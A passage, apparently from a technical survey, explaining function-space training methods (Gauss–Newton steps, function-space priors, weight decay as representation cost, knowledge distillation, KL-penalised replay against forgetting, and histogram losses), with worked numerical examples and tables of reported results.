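Suppose a model has output $f=\theta^2$, the label is 2 and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta^2-2)^2$. At $\theta=0.5$ the gradient is −1.75 and the full second derivative is −2.5. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the full second derivative, moves to $\theta=-0.2$, where the output is 0.04 and the fit is worse. The Gauss–Newton matrix is 1, so the Gauss–Newton step moves to $\theta=2.25$. This is the right direction but too far, with an output of 5.06. Half the step gives an output of 1.89. Practical versions of Gauss–Newton therefore try several step lengths and keep the best.

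Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, applied the method to language models with up to 150 million parameters. They compared it with Muon and SOAP, two recent optimisers that use cheaper information about curvature. These are the steps needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25 with enormous batches:

| Optimiser | Tokens per step | Steps | Total tokens |
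|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | about 70 billion |
| Gauss–Newton, each layer separately | 120 million | 78 | about 9 billion |
| Gauss–Newton, full | 240 million | 54 | about 13 billion |

The step counts make the method look faster than it is. Abreu and colleagues find each Gauss–Newton step by running Muon on a linearised copy of the model with small batches, so a step on 240 million tokens contains about 1,800 Muon updates. Their implementation is about 1.5 times slower than standard training, and they present the method as a measure of what better curvature information could achieve.

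The benefit also depends on batch size. With 3 billion training tokens in total, Gauss–Newton and SOAP performed similarly at batch sizes up to 4 million tokens. At 120 million tokens per batch, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45, while AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, stayed above 4.4. But AdamW reached 3.40 with batches of 1.2 million tokens. Controlling the step in function space therefore preserved most of the model's quality with very few updates, but did not produce a better model than ordinary training with more updates.

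The layer-by-layer result may matter for FRM, which also needs the inverse of a very large matrix. Ignoring the interactions between layers did little harm here, but nobody has shown that FRM's variances would be as accurate under the same approximation.

### Priors over functions

A prior can compare a network with a function chosen in advance, rather than with a recent version of itself as step control does. The usual Gaussian prior over parameters leads to weight decay, but the most probable parameters need not give the most probable function, because which parameters are most probable depends on how the network is parameterised. Wolpert derived a correction for this in 1993, but it can't be used for large networks because it involves the determinant of a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter.

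Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, propose a cheaper alternative called function-space empirical Bayes. It keeps the ordinary loss on the training labels and adds a penalty at a set of unlabelled "context" inputs:

$$\frac{\tau_f}{2}\sum_kf_k^\top K^{-1}f_k+\frac{\tau_\theta}{2}\|\theta\|^2,\qquad K=hh^\top+I.$$

Here $f_k$ lists the network's scores for class $k$ at the context inputs, and each row of $h$ contains a fixed network's features for one of those inputs. The constants $\tau_f$ and $\tau_\theta$ set the strengths of the two parts. The reference function gives every class a score of zero, and therefore equal probability, so the penalty discourages confident predictions at the context inputs.

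The matrix $K$ makes the penalty depend on how similar the inputs are. Suppose two context inputs each have a single feature, equal to 1. Then $K$ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Scores of 1 and 1 give $f_k^\top K^{-1}f_k=2/3$, while scores of 1 and −1 give 2. The penalty is therefore three times as large when the two inputs get opposite scores as when they get the same score.

Accuracy barely changed when Rudner and colleagues compared the method with a penalty on parameters alone, using ResNet-18 image networks. The method raised accuracy from 93.8% to 94.1% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and from 94.9% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10. For a network already trained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.2% with either method.

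Calibration improved much more. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a network is 90% confident in a group of predictions and 87% of them are right, the gap is 3 percentage points. In the same three tests, this error fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, from 3.0% to 2.1%, and from 3.2% to 1.3%.

The method also helped networks recognise images unlike their training data. Rudner and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more uncertain prediction than a random familiar one. For the network trained on clothing, AUROC rose from 94.9% to 99.9% with MNIST digits as the unfamiliar images. But the context inputs were handwritten Japanese characters, which look far more like digits than clothes do. The penalty had in effect trained the network to be unsure about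 handwriting, so the result is weaker evidence that the method helps with other unfamiliar images.

### Images from a vision–language model

Suitable context images aren't always available, especially in medicine, so Hao, Tang and colleagues generate them in *Function-Space Empirical Bayes Regularisation with Large Vision–Language Model Priors* (2026). They give a few training images and a written request to a model that processes both images and text. It produces a detailed prompt, from which a generative model makes new images. A second large model, left unchanged, supplies the features for $K$. The network uses dropout in both training and prediction and averages its predictions over several runs, so ordinary dropout is the closest baseline.

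These are the accuracies with full training data. PathMNIST is a set of medical images.

| Accuracy (%) | Generated context | Earlier version | Dropout | Parameter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.24 | 99.11 | 99.32 | 99.09 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.96 | 90.46 | 92.29 | 91.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.73 | 75.67 | 81.57 | 72.98 |
| PathMNIST | 87.23 | 87.69 | 86.54 | 87.72 |

The gain over dropout was clear only on CIFAR-10. With a quarter of the training data the gap was wider, at 74.9% against 70.5%, though dropout's results varied a lot between runs.

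The calibration errors follow a different pattern:

| Calibration error (%) | Generated context | Earlier version | Dropout | Parameter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| PathMNIST | 3.8 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 |

On three of the four data sets, both function-space methods were worse calibrated than a network with only a parameter penalty. Rudner and colleagues found the opposite for the earlier version. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, so neither result refutes the other, but the penalty evidently does not always improve calibration.

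Hao and colleagues also varied the inputs and the features separately. On CIFAR-10, replacing the generated images with ordinary training images left accuracy about the same, at 83.9%, but lowered the AUROC for photographs of house numbers from 85.6% to 80.9%. Keeping the generated images but taking the features from an untrained network lowered accuracy to 81.6%, the same as with dropout. The accuracy gain therefore seems to come from the large model's features, which contain information from its own training data, while the choice of inputs mainly affects how the network handles unfamiliar images.

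### Weight decay as a penalty on functions

Many networks are trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with weight decay, which already favours some functions over others. This isn't obvious from the penalty, because it measures the size of the weights. *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* (2017) points out that this size isn't a property of the function, since different weights can produce the same function.

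Minimisation removes the ambiguity. Let $C(\theta)$ be half the sum of the squared weights. Any function has a cheapest set of weights, or at least a lower limit on their cost, so we can define

$$\rho(f)=\inf_{\theta:\,f_\theta=f}C(\theta).$$

Minimising the training loss plus $\lambda C(\theta)$ over parameters then gives the same lowest value as minimising the training loss plus $\lambda\rho(f)$ over the functions the network can represent. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) calls $\rho$ the representation cost and develops a general theory of it.

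For one hidden unit, $v\max(0,wx-b)$, the cost is $\tfrac12(v^2+w^2)$ if biases are free. This is never less than $|vw|$, and equals it when $v$ and $w$ have the same size. The function $4\max(0,x)$ costs 8.5 with weights of 4 and 1, but only 4 with weights of 2 and 2. That 4 is also the change in slope at $x=0$. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019), by Savarese and colleagues, extended this to wide networks with one input and one hidden layer. If the network can also add a straight line at no cost, as in Ongie and Parhi's version, the result is

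$$\rho(f)=\int|f''(x)|\,dx,$$

the total change in slope, counting both increases and decreases.

Any function that fits the points $(1,2)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,7)$ from earlier sections has a penalty of at least 3, because its slope has to average 1 between the first two points and 4 between the last two. Only $x+1+3\max(0,x-2)$, which joins the points with straight segments, achieves that minimum. Between $x=1$ and $x=3$ alone, the quadratic through the same points has a penalty of 6, and the cubic with $c=100$ has a penalty of about 600.

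A stronger penalty makes the change in slope smaller but leaves some training error. The change in slope that minimises average squared error plus $\lambda\rho(f)$ is $3-9\lambda$, until it reaches zero at $\lambda=1/3$. The prediction at $x=4$ falls from 11 with a vanishing penalty to 10.4 at $\lambda=0.1$ and to 9, the least-squares line's prediction, at $\lambda=1/3$.

Weight decay therefore ranks perfect fits that FRM's hyper-model objective scores equally, however weak the penalty is. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves, for networks with one hidden layer and suitable losses, that as the penalty shrinks, the parameters that minimise the penalised loss can approach only the smallest of those that minimise the unpenalised loss. These results concern the true minimum of the objective, which gradient descent may not find, but they are a further reason to compare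 FRM with ERM plus weight decay as well as with plain ERM.

For networks with several inputs, the representation cost still measures changes in slope, but across flat creases that can lie in any direction. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) gives the exact formula, which uses the Radon transform.

Adding layers changes which functions weight decay favours. A four-layer network without activation functions multiplies its input by a matrix, and the smallest sum of squared weights that produces this matrix is four times the sum of the square roots of its singular values. This minimum is 4 for a matrix that passes on only the first of two inputs, and also 4 for one that passes on only the second. It is about 5.7 for their average, which passes on both at half strength. With two layers, the minimum would be 2 for all three matrices. Deep networks with weight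 decay thus favour a few strong features over many weak ones. Ongie and Parhi prove the corresponding result for ReLU networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and outputs, where the average of two functions can likewise have a larger minimum than either function, which is impossible for a norm.

*Inductive Bias of Neural Networks and Selected Applications* (Heiss, 2024) derives an explicit function penalty that matches weight decay in sufficiently wide deep ReLU networks. It also proves that no shallow Gaussian process (a prior under which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian) has the same inductive bias. Rudner and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with fixed features, which probably can't reproduce the effect of weight decay in a deep network. Their objective includes both weight decay and a penalty based on this prior.

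## Training language models to match another model's predictions

Distillation can work without labels, unlike the penalties in the previous section, which usually accompany an ordinary loss on labels. It trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher, so the main objective compares two functions. Developers use distillation to make small language models from large ones, so it has been tested at a much larger scale than functional risk minimisation (FRM). A student can benefit from more informative targets, from information that the teacher has and the training text lacks, or from a better choice of texts on which to compare the two models. Most experiments change at least two of these at once, which makes it hard to tell what produced the gains.

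### A distribution as the target

Distillation replaces the usual target, the single token that came next, with the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the teacher gives token $a$ the probability $p_a$ and the student gives it $q_a$, the loss at that position is

$$-\sum_a p_a\ln q_a,$$

which, like any cross-entropy loss, is an entropy (here the teacher's) plus a KL divergence (here from the teacher to the student).

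Suppose a text begins "The cat slept on the" and only three tokens can follow. The teacher gives "mat", "sofa" and "roof" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The distillation loss is 1.02, of which 0.90 is entropy and 0.12 is divergence. With a single observed token as the target, the loss would be 0.69, 1.61 or 1.20. The gradient for each of the student's scores is its probability minus the target:

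| Target | "mat" | "sofa" | "roof" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mat" observed | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "sofa" observed | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| "roof" observed | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Teacher's distribution | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

If the next token follows the teacher's probabilities, averaging the first three rows in those proportions gives the last row exactly. Distillation then gives the student the same average gradient as ordinary training, but without the noise from which token happened to come next. The variance of that noise, summed over the three scores, is 0.54, while the squared length of the average gradient is 0.06. Ordinary training would need nine observations of this context to reduce the noise to the size of the average gradient, and a long context rarely occurs more than once.

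This advantage shrinks with more data, because noise averages out over similar contexts. The teacher's errors remain however much text the student trains on. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a student that copies the teacher perfectly has an average loss 0.024 above the lowest possible.

Many versions also divide both models' scores by a temperature $\tau$ before computing probabilities. At $\tau=4$ the teacher's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26, which gives the less likely tokens more influence.

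### Students that don't match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that distilled image networks often don't closely approximate their teacher's function. They measured fidelity, meaning how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, separately from accuracy on new images.

When distilling a small network on MNIST digits with enough extra images of handwritten characters, the student and teacher chose the same class for over 99% of test images. For ResNet-56, a larger network, on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, although the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle have matched it exactly. With a small distillation set, the student was also more accurate than the teacher, an advantage that can't have come from copying the teacher faithfully. Adding synthetic images raised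 agreement but lowered the student's accuracy.

Fidelity is more useful when the teacher is much better than the student. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, accuracy rose with agreement, but only slightly. High agreement can still be misleading. Students of a completely different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much as its own students did, presumably because accurate networks are right about many of the same images. The clearest benefit was in calibration, where the student closest to an ensemble was always the best calibrated.

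The main obstacle was optimisation. A ResNet-20 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a weighted average of random parameters and the teacher's parameters. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the teacher's parameters had a weight of 37.5%, but the student still ended up far from the teacher when that weight was 25% or less.

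*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports something similar for language models. Distillation made students' answers more like their teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the correlation between this similarity and performance was weak and not statistically significant. So distillation doesn't seem to work by bringing the two functions close together. The argument from noise still holds, because it requires only that the teacher's targets push the student in a useful direction.

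### Counting the teacher's compute

Distillation looks less attractive once the budget includes the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their students learned from the teacher's distributions alone, at a temperature of 1, which worked best. They fitted the student's loss on real text, $L_S$, with the formula

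$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters and $D_S$ is its number of training tokens. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted positive constants. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including models stronger than those used in the fit. The teacher's size and training data matter only through $L_T$.

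A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the factors in front of the last bracket, which measure how hard the teacher is to imitate. Past some point the second effect is larger, so improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to a difference in how well the two models can learn, and a difference in size is only one possible cause of that.

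Training a student with 1 billion parameters to match a teacher with 7 billion can take about 13 times as much compute as training the student without a teacher, if the total includes training the teacher. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and prediction takes two. If the student trains on 100 billion tokens, its own training takes $0.6\times10^{21}$ operations, and the teacher's predictions take $1.4\times10^{21}$. Training the teacher on 20 tokens per parameter adds $5.9\times10^{21}$.

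If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training up to a compute threshold that rises with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training catches up. If the compute budget must also cover training the teacher, and the teacher is used for only one student, ordinary training always gives the lower loss. Distillation can still be worthwhile when the teacher is used to train many students or has other uses.

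This pattern fits the account of noise and teacher error above, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of richer targets. Each teacher was trained on a different part of the text collection from its student, so its predictions also carried information from passages that weren't in the student's training data. Busbridge and colleagues say the field has no consensus on why distillation works.

### Learning from the student's own text

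The teacher can supply a distribution after any piece of text, so a distillation method must specify which texts to use. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on answers it didn't write, usually the teacher's. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) explains that a student trained only on the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes, so those mistakes can build up over a long answer. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher provides a target at each token.

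On-policy methods often also reverse the KL divergence. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL averages over the student's. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Two imperfect students compare as follows:

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

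Forward KL favours the student that covers both good tokens, and reverse KL favours the one that avoids the bad token.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separately varied the source of the training text (student or teacher) and the direction of the KL divergence. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL gave 71–73% with either source and at both learning rates tested, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and worked better on the student's text.

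This may be because reverse KL multiplies each token's gradient by the student's own probability for that token. For the first student in the table, the gradient on the second token's score is −0.485 under forward KL but only −0.045 under reverse KL. A student trained with reverse KL can therefore take a long time to learn a good token to which it currently gives low probability, and text written by the teacher may contain many such tokens. Piskorz and colleagues did find one consistent benefit of the student's text, better performance on harder versions of the arithmetic task, but it didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

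Even when the student's text helps, it may not need to be fresh. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, had the student write its answers once, before training, and reused them throughout. This was more accurate than standard on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs and trained up to 11.4 times faster. Two of the pairs show when it helps (accuracy on competition mathematics, in per cent):

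| | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Nemotron-Cascade-2, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Initial overlap with the teacher | 62.5 | 89.3 |
| Student before training | 18.3 | 67.1 |
| Fresh answers throughout | 44.9 | 74.1 |
| Initial answers reused | 57.4 | 74.1 |
| Teacher | 62.1 | 74.4 |

Overlap is the average share of the student's 64 most likely next tokens that are also among the teacher's 64 most likely. Across the 17 pairs, overlap had a correlation of −0.73 with the gain from reusing answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when the two models differ a lot, the student's new answers grow longer and drift into text where the teacher's predictions are a poor guide. Using the teacher's answers also did worse than reusing the student's. Zhao and colleagues' loss is a sampled form of reverse KL, so this result agrees with what Piskorz and colleagues found for reverse KL.

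The version with reused answers is closer to a function-space loss than it looks. For a sampled token $y$, training minimises $-A\ln q(y)$, where $A=\ln p(y)-\ln q(y)$ is held constant when computing the gradient. If the tokens are fixed, this has exactly the same gradient as

$$\tfrac12\left(\ln q(y)-\ln p(y)\right)^2.$$

The student minimises the average squared difference between two functions, its own log-probabilities and the teacher's, over a fixed set of inputs. Since the teacher and the loss formula stayed the same, the gains over fresh answers are good evidence that the choice of inputs matters.

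### Giving the teacher extra context

The teacher can be the same model as the student, with access to more information. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a method in which the student sees only a problem, while the teacher also sees a reference answer or a worked solution.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) uses the same idea to teach a model new facts from documents. Its method, DiSC, splits a document at a sentence boundary. A frozen copy of the original model reads everything before the boundary and predicts the tokens of the next sentence. The student predicts the same tokens without the earlier text, and training minimises the KL divergence from the frozen copy's predictions to the student's. If a document reports that a company has moved to Bergen, the frozen copy will give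 "Bergen" a high probability in later sentences about the company's office, and the student has to store the fact in its parameters to do the same.

They tested this on synthetic news articles that contradict what the models had learned. These are scores for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct:

| | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
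| Fine-tuning, best for new facts | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning, limited forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC, limited forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

For the last two rows, Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the learning rate at which the model learned the most facts without any of the other three scores falling by more than about five points. Much of the difference in forgetting between the second row and the last therefore comes from the learning rate. DiSC itself helps the model learn more while forgetting a similar amount.

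Extra context can't be the whole reason. An earlier method also used a teacher that had read the document, but compared the models on continuations the teacher wrote. Under the same selection rule, it scored only 32.1 on new facts, less than ordinary fine-tuning, so the text used for the comparison seems to matter here too.

### Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its earlier self

Fine-tuning often damages older abilities, as the second row of that table shows. One remedy, the language-model counterpart of the penalty that Benjamin and colleagues used on shuffled digits, is to use the model's earlier self as a teacher on old kinds of text. The loss becomes

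$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $x$ ranges over contexts from the old text, known as replay data.

The original training text is often unavailable, but a language model can generate similar text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. To reduce forgetting, they replayed either real pages or self-generated ones, and applied either the KL penalty or an ordinary next-token loss to that text. The KL penalty reduced forgetting the most, though the next-token loss was only slightly worse, and self-generated text worked as well as real text.

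They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To generate replay text, they gave the model only the marker that begins a document, and it produced passages resembling research abstracts, stories and code. Because Llama's training data are not public, they also used text collected for another model, OLMo 3, as a substitute. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. The next-token loss on the substitute text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay.

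The comparison on substitute text is good evidence for comparing functions, because the passages were the same and only the targets differed. A next-token loss trains the model to imitate OLMo's collection, which changes the model further, whereas the KL penalty only penalises changes to its predictions on those passages. This agrees with the result of Benjamin and colleagues on stored images.

### Why the two losses differ on self-generated text

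On text the model generated, the two losses have the same gradient on average. As in the three-token example, each token is a random draw from $\pi_0$, so averaging the gradients for observed tokens gives the gradient for the full distribution. The equality requires sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities, so it doesn't hold for real text, whose tokens follow some other distribution.

The variance of the gradient differs greatly between the two losses, especially at the start. Before the first update, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_0$ and the KL penalty has a gradient of exactly zero. If the original model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the next-token loss's gradient still has a variance of 0.54 at that position, all of it noise. A large batch would average most of this noise away. Marek and colleagues used replay batches a quarter the size of the other batches, and they attribute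 the remaining difference between the losses to small batches and this extra variance. Since the texts and the average gradient are the same, this comparison isolates the benefit of richer targets, and in the 205-million-parameter model that benefit was small.

### Capacity still limits retention

A penalty can specify which predictions to preserve, but it can't increase a model's capacity, which studies put at about 2 to 4 bits per parameter for modern language models. Marek and colleagues pre-trained models with 6 million parameters on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish, always with a KL penalty. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Another, pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, was close to its capacity, and every improvement in Spanish came with some loss in English. The strength of the penalty only determined how much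 English was lost.

The conflict mostly disappears when the model has enough capacity for both, as in the earlier example where one output had to fit ten different labels. Among models with the same loss after pre-training, larger ones forgot less, with or without replay, although replay had a greater effect than model size.

A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but halving it roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same loss on the new task. With replay, a high learning rate caused little forgetting, so fine-tuning took less time. Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters, and only the Llama experiment was at the billion-parameter scale.

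### Replay with text from the open web

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested larger models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models through low-rank adapters on five writing tasks, such as composing headlines, with 1,000 examples each. Their KL penalty applied to the new task's own inputs, and for replay they used an ordinary next-token loss on public web text. These are average changes in points across the four model sizes:

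| Web texts per new example | KL penalty | Loss on general tests | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | none | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Without protection against forgetting, the 14-billion-parameter model's average on the general tests fell by 20.9 points, to below the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average before training. Training adapters with less than half a per cent of the model's parameters was enough to cause this drop. Combining a weak penalty with replay prevented over four fifths of the forgetting without reducing performance on the new task.

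Two of these results seem to conflict with those of Marek and colleagues. First, the next-token loss on substitute text helped here but did harm in the Verilog experiment, possibly because plain fine-tuning did so much damage here that even imperfect replay text was an improvement. Second, Riemer and colleagues found text generated by the model itself too repetitive to make much difference, whereas Marek and colleagues got varied passages from a bare starting marker. The way the text is generated may matter, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

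The larger Qwen models also forgot more, whereas larger models forgot less in the smaller-scale experiments. Riemer and colleagues chose one learning rate from trial runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size. The best learning rate often changes with size, so the one they chose may have been too high for the largest models. Marek and colleagues instead trained models of different sizes until they reached the same loss on the new task.

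### Whether KL on the new task predicts forgetting

Penalising changes in a model's predictions on old text requires some knowledge of that text. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that measuring the change on the *new* task is enough to predict forgetting. They first compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers from elsewhere, with reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, even without an explicit KL penalty.

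To study why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. They trained a network to classify images of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so many different functions could be perfectly accurate. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" 0.2 and "9" 0.3. Discarding the wrong answer and rescaling gives "4" about 0.71 and "8" about 0.29, at a KL divergence of 0.36 from the original. Always answering "8" is equally correct, but its divergence is 1.61. Of all the correct distributions, the rescaled one is closest to the original, and reinforcement learning moves towards it by sampling answers and keeping the right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning converges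 to the closest correct solution.

Across training methods, forgetting on the clothing images followed a single curve when plotted against forward KL on the digits. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, changes in hidden activations explained at most 55%, and changes in the parameters explained between 34% and 58%. This agrees with the earlier evidence that distance between parameters is a poor guide to how much a function has changed. For language models, the same kind of fit explained 71%.

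They also tested the idea by changing the targets used in supervised training. Training on the closest correct labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused roughly as little forgetting as that network had shown. Forgetting therefore depended more on the distribution the model learned than on the training algorithm.

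Padmanabhan and colleagues checked the prediction on language models learning from documents, and got these correlations between forgetting and the average KL divergence on the training text:

| Model | Documents | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
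| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six fine-tuned models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting than the news did, so there was less of it to predict. These correlations are too weak to overturn the earlier result, but they don't support it either.

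There is also reason to expect a weaker link between KL on the new task and forgetting when the task is to learn facts. The digit problem has correct solutions close to the original network, but learning from a document that contradicts the model's beliefs requires a large change in its predictions. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.9 requires a forward KL of at least 2.2 at that point, whatever the training method. A high KL on the training text can then mean that the model has learned the new facts well, which makes it a weaker indicator of damage elsewhere. And since any function distance depends on the inputs used to measure it, the link is an empirical regularity that may fail for some tasks.

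The evidence that training on a model's own outputs reduces forgetting is weaker than the evidence that KL predicts forgetting. In controlled distillation experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, training on the student's text did not reduce forgetting. Whichever model wrote the text, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times higher. This is compatible with KL as a predictor, because larger steps usually change a model's predictions more.

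Penalising the divergence on new inputs has given mixed results. In Riemer and colleagues' Qwen experiments, it cut forgetting from 15.4 points to 1.2 without using any old text. When Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty to fine-tuning on the news articles, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered about 4 of the 15 points it had lost on following instructions, but Llama scored 3 points lower with the penalty than without it.

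## Predicting a distribution where a number would do

In distillation, the target distribution comes from another model, but a network can also train on a distribution when each example has a single number as its label. Even when the user wants only a number, networks that predict a histogram and report its mean often outperform networks that predict the number directly. *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (Imani and White, 2018) introduced the histogram loss, the most widely used method of this kind. Its usual version, HL-Gauss, uses a Gaussian to spread each label across the histogram's bins.

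### One label in five bins

Suppose a network predicts house prices between €0 and €500,000. Instead of one output it has five scores, one for each bin of €100,000, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $h_1,\dots,h_5$. One house in the training set sold for €230,000. HL-Gauss centres a Gaussian on that price, with a standard deviation fixed in advance, here €75,000. The target $c_i$ for a bin is the share of the Gaussian that lies in it, rescaled so that the five shares add up to 1. The loss is the cross-entropy

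$$-\sum_{i=1}^{5}c_i\ln h_i.$$

| Bin (thousand euros) | Target | Network's probability | Gradient for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 0.040 | 0.1 | 0.060 |
| 100–200 | 0.303 | 0.2 | −0.103 |
| 200–300 | 0.481 | 0.3 | −0.181 |
| 300–400 | 0.164 | 0.3 | 0.136 |
| 400–500 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 0.088 |

As in distillation, the gradient is the network's probability minus the target. The loss is 1.38, and the lowest possible loss is the target's entropy, 1.19. The network predicts a price by multiplying each probability by the centre of its bin and adding up the results, which currently gives €260,000. A network that matched the target exactly would predict a price within €300 of the true one.

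One-hot and two-hot targets are simpler. A one-hot target puts all the probability in the bin that contains the label, so the best possible prediction here is €250,000, which is €20,000 too high. A two-hot target divides the probability between the two nearest bin centres, with 0.2 at €150,000 and 0.8 at €250,000, so its mean is exactly €230,000. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* that the rounding error of HL-Gauss is at most half a bin width if the range is wide enough. In practice the error is much smaller, because the Gaussian covers several bins and networks typically use about 100 bins.

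The width of the Gaussian is a setting, not an estimate of how uncertain the price is. If identical houses sell for €130,000 and €330,000 equally often, the best histogram has a bump at each price, blurred by the same amount for every house. The target is computed from the label alone, so unlike a teacher's soft targets, it contains no new information about the example.

The loss is closer to squared error than it looks. If the network could only produce Gaussians of the same width $\sigma$ as the target, with mean $\mu$, then apart from rounding and the ends of the range the KL divergence from target to prediction would be

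$$\frac{(\mu-y)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is ordinary squared error. Any advantage must therefore come from letting the histogram take other shapes on its way to the target, or from the softmax that produces it.

### Distributions of labels and distributions of returns

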